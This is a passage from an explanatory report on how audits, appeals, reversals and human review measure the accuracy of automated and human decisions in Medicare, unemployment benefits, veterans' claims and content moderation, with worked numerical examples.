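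The auditors drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals and 250 payment refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued during one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and doctors read the medical records in some cases. The audit found that 13% of the refused authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and that 18% of the refused payment requests met both those rules and the plan's own billing rules.

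Many of the wrong authorization refusals occurred because insurers applied clinical criteria of their own that were not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. The inspector general found these errors by checking the refusals against Medicare's rules, which legally governed the decisions. A reviewer who used the insurer's criteria would have marked the same refusals correct.

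The other main problem was that insurers had refused some requests for lack of documents, although the auditors found enough in the patients' existing records to justify approval. Insurers also wrongly refused some payments because staff had overlooked a document during manual review, and others because they had not programmed or updated their systems correctly. As with BAM, the audit measured a process that combined human and automated work, and it gave no separate error rate for automated decisions.

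In response to the audit, CMS, which oversees the plans, accepted the inspector general's recommendations and in 2023 changed its rules to let insurers use internal criteria only when Medicare's own criteria are not fully established.

Becker's reports in *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* that members of Congress have cited a much higher figure from a 2018 inspector general report, which found that plans overturned 75% of the denials that were appealed. That figure leaves out denials that were never appealed, so the 13% from a random sample is the better guide to authorization refusals in general.

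### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse claimants of fraud without any human decision. Claimants found to have committed fraud could have to repay the benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount. O'Rourke reports a 93% error rate in the system's first two years and a later settlement of $20 million.

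The 93% error rate applies only to fraud findings, though it is often taken for the error rate of the whole system. The agency reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and reversed 20,965 of them. It later expanded the review to more cases. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) gives error rates of 85% for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% for 22,589 findings in which staff had some part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between these rates does not measure how many errors their involvement prevented.

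Claimants who sued over the system described how it misread ordinary wage records. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the software spread them evenly across the weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, the software would assign $500 to every week. The worker would then seem to have hidden $500 in wages during each week on benefits.

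The software then sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account that people no longer checked once their benefits had ended. If the worker didn't answer within ten days, the software could treat that as grounds for a finding of fraud. A worker could lose at both stages without anyone checking pay records for the disputed weeks.

### WISeR: checks on speed, little evidence on accuracy

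CMS said it would audit the companies in its WISeR prior authorization pilot "to prevent inappropriate denials" and hold them to a measure of accuracy. In a June letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) quoted that promise and asked when the public would see the first audit.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March for records including accuracy tests and audits. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September. It published more than 800 others on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). The list of released records on EFF's case page includes a guide to audit procedures and quality measures, weekly status reports and correspondence with the companies, but no results from any accuracy audit.

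The correspondence is mostly about delays and paperwork. Hanson reports that CMS found 459 cases in New Jersey awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company there was supposed to decide within three days. The company in Arizona had sent no decision letters. CMS also told Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington state, that its letters were blank or incomplete and that its pattern of denials raised questions. The Arizona company replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

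CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) attributes this to missed 72-hour deadlines, not to a finding that Virtix's decisions were wrong. Deadlines are much easier to enforce than accuracy because a timestamp shows whether a decision was late, but a clinician has to read the file to tell whether it was correct.

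EFF (2026) found in the records that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. These counts justify an audit, but they don't establish that the denials were wrong, because doctors may have sent incomplete requests while learning a new process.

CMS's own actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a critical account of the pilot. CMS cuts a company's pay for poor quality scores, which reflect both timeliness and accuracy, but EFF found that the cut is only 5% to 10%. A company that lost 10% could make up the money by refusing about 11% more requests of the same value, provided nobody overturned those refusals on appeal.

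The extent of automation is also unclear. On paper, WISeR is at the assisting end of the range of automation because a clinician reviews every refusal. EFF notes that little is known about the companies' AI systems, and that software recommendations often influence the people who review them, according to research. An audit could test for this influence by comparing the software's recommendation, the clinician's decision and an independent reference decision in the same cases.

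### Errors in the direction nobody samples

Before 2001, BAM measured wrong payments but not wrong denials. Its data on paid claims start in January 1988, so for more than 13 years a state could have lowered its measured error rate by denying every doubtful claim. The Department of Labor also relaxed its sampling requirements during the COVID-19 pandemic, when claimants most needed denials to be measured. Only seven states sampled denials in 2021, and the department published no national rates for that year.

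When a state pays a claim wrongly, BAM calculates what the claimant should have received, but it does not estimate the total benefits that people lose through wrong denials. O'Rourke cites a 1998 pilot study that put this loss at more than 3% of regular state benefits, and a 2022 estimate by California's Legislative Analyst's Office of $500 million to $1 billion a year in that state.

BAM's two main error rates also can't be compared directly, because they treat finality rules differently. The overpayment rate leaves out cases where a finality rule prevents the state from recovering the money, but the improper denial rate still includes cases where a finality rule prevents the state from paying someone it wrongly denied.

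Audits that examine only adverse decisions can't measure recall, because they leave out cases the system should have flagged but didn't. The inspector general sampled only refusals, and Michigan reviewed only findings of fraud.

The gap matters for WISeR because one of its companies planned to start by automatically approving every request. Innovaccer, which handles requests in Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would do this until its software was finished, according to EFF. An audit of refusals would have no cases from that period, so only a sample of approvals could show how often the company had authorised care that failed Medicare's criteria. The pilot was set up to prevent spending on such care.

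## What do appeals reveal that audits miss?

Appeals can uncover mistakes too rare for an audit sample to catch reliably. Suppose a fault in the invented agency's software wrongly denies 20 claims a month, all from people paid in a foreign currency. An audit of 400 of the month's 20,000 denials has about a two-in-three chance of missing all 20. If three in ten of the people affected appeal, the agency will receive about six appeals, and the staff who read them may notice what they have in common.

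Claimants also know things that aren't in the file, such as whether an employer under-reported their pay. But as with complaints, people choose whether to appeal, so appeals are a poor guide to how common mistakes are.

### Who appeals, and at what cost

Most people who could appeal don't. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the prior authorization refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers issued in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. The share ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health.

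Some patients don't have time to appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that an initial refusal delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Many patients pay a daily hospital charge while they wait. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) cites a nursing home operator who helped residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays and said they won every time. A resident without that help might have left after the first refusal.

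Appeal and overturn rates also vary by type of decision. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 19.6% of refusals for scheduled ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of refusals but won 63.9%. The equipment refusals look worse by overturn rate, but appeals overturned about 5% of all ambulance refusals and only 1% of all equipment refusals. Neither comparison shows which group had more wrong refusals, because nobody reviewed most of them a second time.

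### Overturn rate and error rate

Of the invented agency's 20,000 denials, 2,000 are wrong. Suppose 1,000 people appeal, and appeals staff decide every appeal correctly.

| | Appealed | Not appealed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong denials | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Correct denials | 400 | 17,600 | 18,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The agency reverses 600 of the 1,000 denials that people appeal, an overturn rate of 60%. Those reversals are 3% of its 20,000 denials. The true error rate is 10%, or 2,000 denials, so the other 1,400 wrong denials stand.

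The overturn rate is so high because 30% of the wrongly denied claimants appealed, compared with about 2% of the correctly denied ones. If 5% of each group had appealed, the 1,000 appeals would have included 100 wrong denials, and the overturn rate would have matched the error rate.

A change in the appeals process can move the overturn rate while the system's accuracy stays the same. If a longer form cut appeals to 300, 270 of them justified, the overturn rate would rise to 90%. If a simpler form raised appeals to 4,000, 1,200 of them justified, the rate would fall to 30%, although twice as many people as before would get the benefit they were owed. The same selection effect applies to any model trained on appealed cases.

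### Reversals as a lower bound

Reversals can set a minimum for the error rate, although they can't estimate it. If the agency admits that 600 of its denials were wrong, at least 600 were wrong, regardless of who appealed or why. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by three authors at Meta, develops this argument for content removals. It reports no data and leaves open whether the minimum would be high enough to be useful.

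The bound depends on several conditions:

- **Same cohort.** Every reversal belongs to the group of decisions under examination, and each decision counts only once.
- **Same evidence.** The second reviewer had the information that was available for the original decision.
- **Same standard.** The reviewer applied the same version of the policy and was no more lenient.
- **Genuine mistakes.** The original decision really did break the policy.

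The last condition can be relaxed with an allowance for reversals that don't reflect a genuine mistake. If ε is the share of such reversals, then:

wrong denials ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals

This minimum still holds when few people appeal or when appeals staff wrongly uphold some denials, but it is less informative because both reduce the count of reversals.

### Checking an error budget

An error budget is the largest share of wrong decisions that an organisation says it will accept. Suppose the agency announces before the month begins that no more than 2% of its denials will be wrong, which would be 400 denials. It later reverses 600, or 3%, so it has missed its target unless some of the reversals were mistaken. The paper recommends publishing the share of mistaken reversals at which the finding would fail:

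break-even share = 1 − (budget × denials) ÷ reversals

break-even share = 1 − 400 ÷ 600 ≈ 33%

The agency exceeded its budget unless at least a third of its reversals were mistaken. It can conclude this without an audit or any information about the people who didn't appeal.

The check also works before all the appeals have arrived. If every reversal is genuine, the agency has exceeded its budget by the 401st reversal. Staff can check the count every day without the special confidence intervals that auditors would need to do the same with a random sample.

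The budget has to be independent of the appeals, because an agency that defined accuracy as the share of denials not reversed would be comparing the reversal rate with itself. The budget also has to be public and fixed in advance, which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't require.

A reversal rate under budget is weak evidence that an agency's decisions are correct. With a budget of 4%, the agency's 3% reversal rate wouldn't reveal a breach, even though 10% of its denials are wrong. The agency could also reduce reversals by granting fewer appeals, without deciding any more cases correctly.

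Sometimes the check can't find a breach even if there is one. If the law allowed only 600 of the 20,000 people to appeal, reversals could never exceed 3%, so they couldn't show a breach of a 4% budget. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* recommends reporting such a result as "uninformative", separately from cases where the check could have found a breach but didn't.

### Reversals that don't show a mistake

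New evidence is a common reason to reverse a decision that was correct when the system made it. Suppose 250 of the agency's 600 successful appellants won because they sent a legible payslip for the first time. The remaining 350 reversals are 1.75% of denials, below the 2% budget, so the agency can no longer conclude that it exceeded the budget.

The agency could estimate how many reversals were mistaken by having experts decide a random sample of successful appeals again from the original files, without knowing the outcomes. It would need a separate sample for each type of denial it wanted an estimate for.

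When reversals exceed a budget, the most likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the reversals and the denials come from different populations. A database of restored claims might include cases from other months, or payments that engineers restored in bulk after withdrawing a faulty update. Staff should check for this mismatch before blaming the system.

Appeals and audits can also miss the same mistakes. Although claimants choose independently to appeal, the agency's own staff decide the appeals. If those staff also compare hourly rates instead of weekly earnings, they will uphold the 500 wrong denials that this misreading causes.

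### A ceiling on recall

Confirmed reports of missed cases set a matching limit on recall. Suppose employers object to some of the agency's approvals, and staff confirm that 500 of those claims should have been denied on the evidence already in the file. The agency therefore missed at least 500 claims that called for a denial. It can't have correctly denied more than 19,400, because it reversed 600 of its 20,000 denials. The most its recall could be is:

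19,400 ÷ (19,400 + 500) ≈ 97.5%

This ceiling is well above the true recall of 91.8%, but it is low enough to show that the agency missed a 98% target. It would still be low enough if a fifth of the 500 corrections were mistaken. More reports would lower the ceiling further, but it is valid however few people report.

The calculation must include correct denials from every part of the agency. If the 20,000 figure left out another 6,000 claims that fraud investigators denied that month, adding them would raise the ceiling to 98.1%, and the apparent breach would disappear. Social networks are particularly at risk of such omissions because several separate systems may remove the same kind of post.

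The agency also can't replace the 19,400 with its audit's best estimate of correct denials. If that estimate were too low, the calculated ceiling could fall below the true recall. The agency could instead use the upper end of the audit's confidence interval, if it accepts the small risk that the interval misses the true number.

### Comparing reversals with an audit

An agency can compare its appeal records with its audit by raising an alarm when reversals exceed the audit's upper limit for wrong denials. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* shows that this check mostly tests whether the measurements are sound, not whether the system is accurate.

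Genuine reversals can't outnumber wrong denials, so if they exceed the upper limit of the audit's 95% interval for wrong denials, that limit is too low. The upper limit of a 95% interval is too low in about 2.5% of samples. If the measurements are sound, genuine reversals will therefore exceed it no more than about 2.5% of the time, however inaccurate the system is.

Suppose the agency audits 400 denials and finds 40 wrong. The upper limit on the error rate is about 13%, or 2,700 of the month's denials, far above the 600 reversals. If the system deteriorated until 20% of denials were wrong, the upper limit would rise to about 24%, or 4,800 denials. Reversals might double to 1,200, but that would still be too few to set off the alarm. An error budget, by contrast, stays at 2% when the audit finds more errors.

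If the alarm goes off, the audit and the appeal records are both worth investigating. Auditors may have sampled from a list that left out claims with paper attachments, or the experts may have misread a rule that appeals staff understood.

### The dispute over Veterans Affairs' automated tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a program called Automated Decision Support in December 2021. It collects medical records for certain disability claims, scans them for keywords and other data, and writes a summary. It also decides whether the file is ready for a human rater or the veteran needs another medical examination. The rater then decides whether the veteran qualifies and for how much.

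In April 2026, a senior VA official told Congress that accuracy was improving, citing a figure of close to 94% over 12 months. That was the highest in two years but still below the department's 96% target. The figure came from a sample of approvals and denials in which reviewers scored the decision on each medical condition.

In an investigation published by KSL, The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, found a different trend in the department's appeal records. Higher-level reviewers sent back about 23% of the decisions they examined in fiscal year 2021 and 35% in fiscal year 2026. Errors in collecting evidence rose from more than 66,000 to more than 329,000 over the same period.

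These figures are consistent with the 94% because the accuracy sample covers the whole caseload, while the higher-level reviews cover only decisions that veterans challenged. Reviewers may also send a case back because the department failed to arrange an examination, and the result may be the same after the examination.

The department said there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors. It attributed the increase to appeals, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. That could account for much of the fivefold rise in evidence errors, but it doesn't directly explain why the share of decisions sent back also rose. When The Beam raised this point, the department's spokesman didn't address it.

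The higher share doesn't prove that decisions got worse, either. With four times as many appeals, the mix of people appealing has probably changed. For example, lawyers may have become better at finding files with a missing examination. More appeals from people with weak cases would have lowered the share.

A Democratic congressional aide blamed the tool directly, and a lawyer who represents veterans called it a contributing cause. The published figures can't confirm either account because they don't distinguish software mistakes from human ones. The VA could investigate by comparing how often reviewers send back claims that went through the tool with the rate for similar claims that didn't. It would need to do this soon because it plans to use the tool for 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

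Individual appeals provide more direct evidence of how the tool can fail. In one 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's service treatment records. The department had denied his asthma claim without an examination. Employees at three regional offices also told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details in documents. These accounts show which errors auditors should look for, but not how often those errors occur.

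### Medicare Advantage appeals

In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on care after a hospital stay, covering 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* says the association and other care providers had asked for this work because earlier figures for all services didn't reflect their experience.

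The last column of the table is the share of refusals appealed multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeeded. The figures for all services cover the whole of 2024 and include partial refusals and partial reversals.

| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals overturned | Reversals as a share of refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All services | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
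| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% |

On appeal, insurers reversed skilled nursing refusals at more than two and a half times the rate for long-term care hospitals, but the shares of all refusals they reversed were much closer. They reversed 95% of the skilled nursing refusals that were appealed, or about 17% of all skilled nursing refusals. If those reversals corrected real errors, at least 17% of the refusals were wrong. The appeals provide no evidence about the 82% that nobody challenged.

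HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) concludes that insurers initially refused some medically necessary care, and raises concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the skilled nursing requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its appealed refusals. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86% between insurers. Differences this large are a reason to audit the insurers' files, but they could reflect who appealed as well as the quality of the original decisions.

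KFF notes that a reversal could mean the insurer was wrong to refuse, or that the original request lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. In the second case, the reversal may not count towards the lower bound on wrong refusals. If a regulator had set a 10% limit on wrong skilled nursing refusals, insurers would have exceeded it unless at least about 41% of their reversals happened for reasons such as missing documents.

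Insurers may also have their own reasons to reverse a refusal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's public star rating. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at appeals, which would make their reversals more reliable evidence of mistakes. KFF suggests that insurers might also reverse refusals to avoid the independent review, and some of those refusals could have been correct.

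Newer figures are less useful for this purpose. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in 2025. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic independent review. The 67% covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7% in 2024. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of appeals, so readers can't calculate reversals as a share of refusals.

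### European dispute bodies

People in the EU can challenge a platform's moderation decision through the platform's own complaints system or an independent dispute body. European Commission figures cited in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* show that users contested about 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems over two years, and platforms reversed about 30%. These totals combine every platform, policy and language, so they can't show whether any one platform met a target.

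The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, checks whether decisions by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other platforms followed the platforms' own rules. It overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

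| What the user challenged | Decisions reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The 59% overturn rate leaves out 7,378 disputes, most of them about suspended accounts, in which the platform didn't provide the content. The Centre decided these in the user's favour by default, without judging whether the platform had followed its rules. Counting them as errors would raise the rate to 88%. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, so the 35% depends on who complained and on which cases platforms were willing or able to provide.

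A few organisations also had a large effect on the results. More than a third of the reviewed cases came from three civil society groups that submitted posts they considered hate speech. Across all users, the Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and just under half of decisions to leave up other content. The overall overturn rate would change if a group focused on misinformation began submitting cases in bulk, since the Centre overturned only 31% of decisions to leave up that kind of content.

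Despite this selection, the disputes can reveal problems that appeals against removals can't. When a post stays up, its author has no reason to appeal, but the people it attacks do. The Slovak group digiQ submitted hate speech, mostly in Slovak, that automated filters had missed or platforms hadn't assessed at all. The Centre found violations in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. This gives platforms good reason to audit a separate sample of Slovak posts, although 84% isn't the error rate for Slovak posts as a whole.

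These findings don't automatically lower the ceiling on a platform's recall, because that calculation counts only mistakes the platform itself confirms. The Centre's decisions aren't binding. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three groups and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

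## Is human review more accurate or more consistent?

The accuracy and consistency of human review depend on what the reviewer is doing. Professionals who decide alone often disagree far more than their managers expect. People who approve or change decisions proposed by software often miss the software's mistakes. When one US agency had attorneys check decisions that others had drafted, a large study found that the checks made no appreciable difference to what happened on appeal.

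### What a fair comparison requires

Many organisations send easy cases to software and hard ones to people. Suppose the invented agency's staff handled only its hardest claims and got 8% of them wrong. The system's error rate across its whole caseload is 3.6%, but it might have got more than 8% of the hard claims wrong.

In a fair test, human reviewers and the automated system decide the same claims using the same evidence and version of the policy. The reviewers don't see the system's answers, and the experts who make the reference decisions don't know what either decided.

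Staff in the test also need to work at their usual pace. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research article *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* reports that judges at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and that a typical case has thousands of pages of exhibits. Ho and colleagues cite a 2008 survey in which 65% of US asylum officers said they lacked the time to decide cases thoroughly. A test that gave these judges or officers a full day for each file would measure a quality of decision that claimants rarely get.

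Suppose the agency's staff and its system each decide the same 1,000 claims.

| | Staff right | Staff wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System right | 940 | 24 | 964 |
| System wrong | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The system made 36 mistakes and the staff made 40. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about two times in three, so the test doesn't show that either is better. If the proportions stayed the same, the agency would need to test more than 10,000 claims to rule out chance.

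In the test of 1,000 claims, experts could find out which side did better by deciding only the 44 on which staff and the system disagreed. Every claim ends in approval or denial, so exactly one side is wrong in each disagreement. Experts would need to check the other claims only to find the 16 that both sides got wrong.

### People deciding alone

In a noise audit, many professionals independently judge the same cases, and the auditor measures how much their answers differ. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe the method in their 2021 book *Noise*, where they define noise as unwanted variation in judgments of the same problem.

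A noise audit at an insurance company, reported in strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, found a median difference of 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between adjusters valuing identical claims. The difference is the gap between two people's figures divided by their average. For example, quotes of $8,000 and $14,000 differ by $6,000, or about 55% of their $11,000 average. When asked how much variation they expected between experts, 828 senior executives gave a median answer of 10%.

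These figures describe amounts of money, so they can't be compared with the 10% repeat disagreement rate for the agency's yes-or-no decisions. Other research also finds that human judgment is inconsistent. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and the difference between two randomly chosen judges was 3.5 years. People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In a blog post on the same research, Collins reports a correlation of only 0.63 between pathologists' first and second ratings of the same biopsy.

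An agency can't measure inconsistency among its officers by comparing how often they deny claims. According to an Econlib review of *Noise*, the largest source of noise in many systems is *pattern noise*, which comes from differences in how individuals react to particular cases. Suppose one officer is strict about pay cuts and lenient about unsafe workplaces, and a colleague is the opposite. Each denies 20 of the same 100 claims, but only ten of those denials overlap. Their denial rates are identical, but they disagree on 20 claims.

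Using a single program to decide every claim removes the differences between officers. The program's decisions may still vary from one run to the next, and when it applies a rule incorrectly, as the agency's system does with weekly earnings, it can make the same error on every claim the rule covers. In a group of officers, only some might make that error, in which case the group would be less consistent than the software but would wrongly deny fewer people.

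Combining several people's independent answers reduces noise, as with the three-reviewer majorities at Pinterest, but it costs more.

### People approving the system's output

Many governments require a person to check or approve an algorithm's decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents of this kind. Green concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.

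One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to software. People follow its advice despite contrary evidence, or fail to act because it gave no warning. Studies have found that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining the software's recommendations doesn't reliably reduce the bias, and in some experiments explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

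People who override software often make the result worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions frequently rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Some judges were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Overrides can do harm even when the reviewer is fairly good at spotting mistakes. Suppose a staff member at the invented agency reads each of the month's 20,000 denials, 2,000 of which are wrong, and can reverse any of them.

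| Wrong denials reversed | Correct denials reversed | Wrong denials left | New wrong approvals | Total errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1,800 | 90 | 1,890 |
| 60% | 5% | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| 60% | 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

Correct denials outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so a reviewer reduces total errors only if they are more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong denial as a correct one. The reviewer in the last row is only six times as likely, so their review adds 600 errors. The agency might still choose to accept that result if it considers a wrong denial much worse than a wrong approval.

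Green also objects that an agency that points to human oversight as a safeguard can adopt a faulty algorithm and let frontline staff, who had no say in its design, take the blame for its mistakes.

The best counter-evidence comes from a study Green cites, which found that staff using a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the tool's errors. People can therefore catch a system's mistakes in at least some settings.

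Benefit claims may also be easier to check than many of the decisions in Green's evidence. A clerk can open a payslip and see that the software misread it, while a judge has no document that shows whether a defendant will reoffend. But the London officers could also check the system's work, by comparing two faces, and they still trusted it too much. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm. His criticism concerns people who step in at the moment of decision, so it doesn't apply directly to auditors who later decide a sample of cases again without seeing the original outcome.

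### Disputed decisions on Reddit

Reddit's volunteer moderators overrule software in large numbers. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities, containing 4.3 million approvals and removals. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same content. Some of the moderators were bots, such as AutoModerator, which can remove comments that contain particular words.

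In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person acted last. In 93% of those, a person approved something a bot had just removed. This pattern accounts for about 81% of the disputed sequences, and Alipour and colleagues call it overmoderation by bots.

The dispute data are good evidence that bots remove a lot of content that moderators want to keep, but they can't show whether people or bots perform better overall, because they include only cases in which someone stepped in. If bots removed 100,000 comments and people restored 5,000, only those 5,000 would count as disputes, and the other 95,000 removals could be right or wrong without affecting the figures. Violations that bots missed would also be scarce in the data, because 95% of the bots' first actions in disputes were removals.

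The scoring also favours people, because the study treats the last action on each case as correct. A person who overrules a bot and isn't reversed is therefore right by definition. The same problem affects the study's comparison of human moderators. Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had, on average, served 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting novices, but it could also mean that senior moderators' decisions stand whether or not they are right.

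The communities had chosen to publish their logs, and most were political or controversial. The researchers also left out everything after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the bots in the logs are older than today's language models. They tested newer models separately on 24,000 cases, half of them disputed, and the models agreed with the final decision less often in the disputed half. Some of those cases may have no settled answer.

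### Checking drafts at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board hears appeals from veterans dissatisfied with the Department of Veterans Affairs' decisions on their claims. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a court, which may reverse the Board's decision or remand it (send it back for more work). For nearly 15 years, the Board's Quality Review programme had full-time staff attorneys check a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memo so the judge could correct it before the decision went out.

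Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used internal records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016 to test whether the Board's review of draft decisions worked. Because the Board chose drafts at random, reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been alike on average, so any later difference in outcomes could be attributed to the review. The study found no noticeable effect on appeals or reversals, and its estimates were precise enough to make a sizeable effect unlikely. Remand rates were also indistinguishable between the two groups, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*.

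For more than a decade, the Board told Congress and the public that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate. It reported 94% for 2018, when it raised its output by 62%.

The experiment compared reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, so it couldn't detect a benefit that improved both equally. For example, judges might have been more careful with all their drafts because any draft could be randomly checked.

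### Why the reviews changed so little

The researchers argue that the programme's two purposes, correcting errors and measuring accuracy, conflicted. Every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate, which was one of the performance measures that affected the Board's funding.

The attorneys applied a very forgiving standard. They found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did in the same decisions. When they found no error in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court reversed or remanded it about three-quarters of the time.

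Under a standard this forgiving, reviewers find few errors to correct. Suppose attorneys check 1,000 drafts and flag 60, matching a 94% accuracy rate, and veterans later appeal a tenth of the decisions, flagged and unflagged alike. Only about six of the 100 appeals would involve a flagged draft. If the court would otherwise send back 75 of the 100, correcting every flagged error could lower that number to 69 at best.

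The result is strong evidence against this programme, but it is only weak evidence about what skilled reviewers could do under a stricter standard. David Ames, a co-author who used to run the review office, told SIEPR that some of the Board's most talented attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been working to reduce errors.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

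The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had once criticised the Board's accuracy rate for understating how accurate its decisions were. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), the Board counted errors, such as those in a decision's format, that wouldn't lead the court to reverse or remand the decision. Excluding them would have raised the published rate for 2001 from 87% to 92% without improving any decisions.

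Definitions of accuracy also differ between agencies. Ho and colleagues report that the Social Security Administration asks whether a decision is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy. The Merit Systems Protection Board also considers style and citation format. A reader can't compare two agencies' accuracy rates without knowing what each counts as an error.

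GAO reviewed the Board again two decades later, and GAO director Elizabeth Curda (2023) presented the findings to a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits*. The attorneys now counted only errors the Board considered "undebatable". Most of the attorneys and their chief had to agree before they could send a judge feedback. The judge could ignore it, and the Board didn't track whether anyone corrected the error. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined, so GAO couldn't verify the rates for those years.

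Curda also reported that the court had wholly or partly remanded more than 80% of appealed decisions from 2019 to 2022. About three-quarters of the reasons for remand concerned inadequate explanations. The Board replied that most remands come from agreements between the parties, not judges' rulings, and that the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions a year. It added that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions.

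The Board is right that 80% isn't its error rate. If veterans appeal 8% of decisions and the court sends back 80% of those, remands amount to about 6% of all decisions. That would fit an accuracy rate of 94%, but only if every unappealed decision was sound. The earlier comparison is stronger evidence against the Board, because its attorneys found far fewer faults than the court did in the same decisions. But a remand for poor reasoning doesn't establish that the veteran should have won.

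GAO noted in 2002 that the department didn't assess whether its adjudicators decided similar cases alike. In 2023 it found that the Board still didn't, and recommended that the Board study how to evaluate consistency. The Board refused, arguing that its judges must be independent and that the law applies differently to different facts. GAO answered that it wanted to find out whether some judges misunderstood the law, not to force them to agree.

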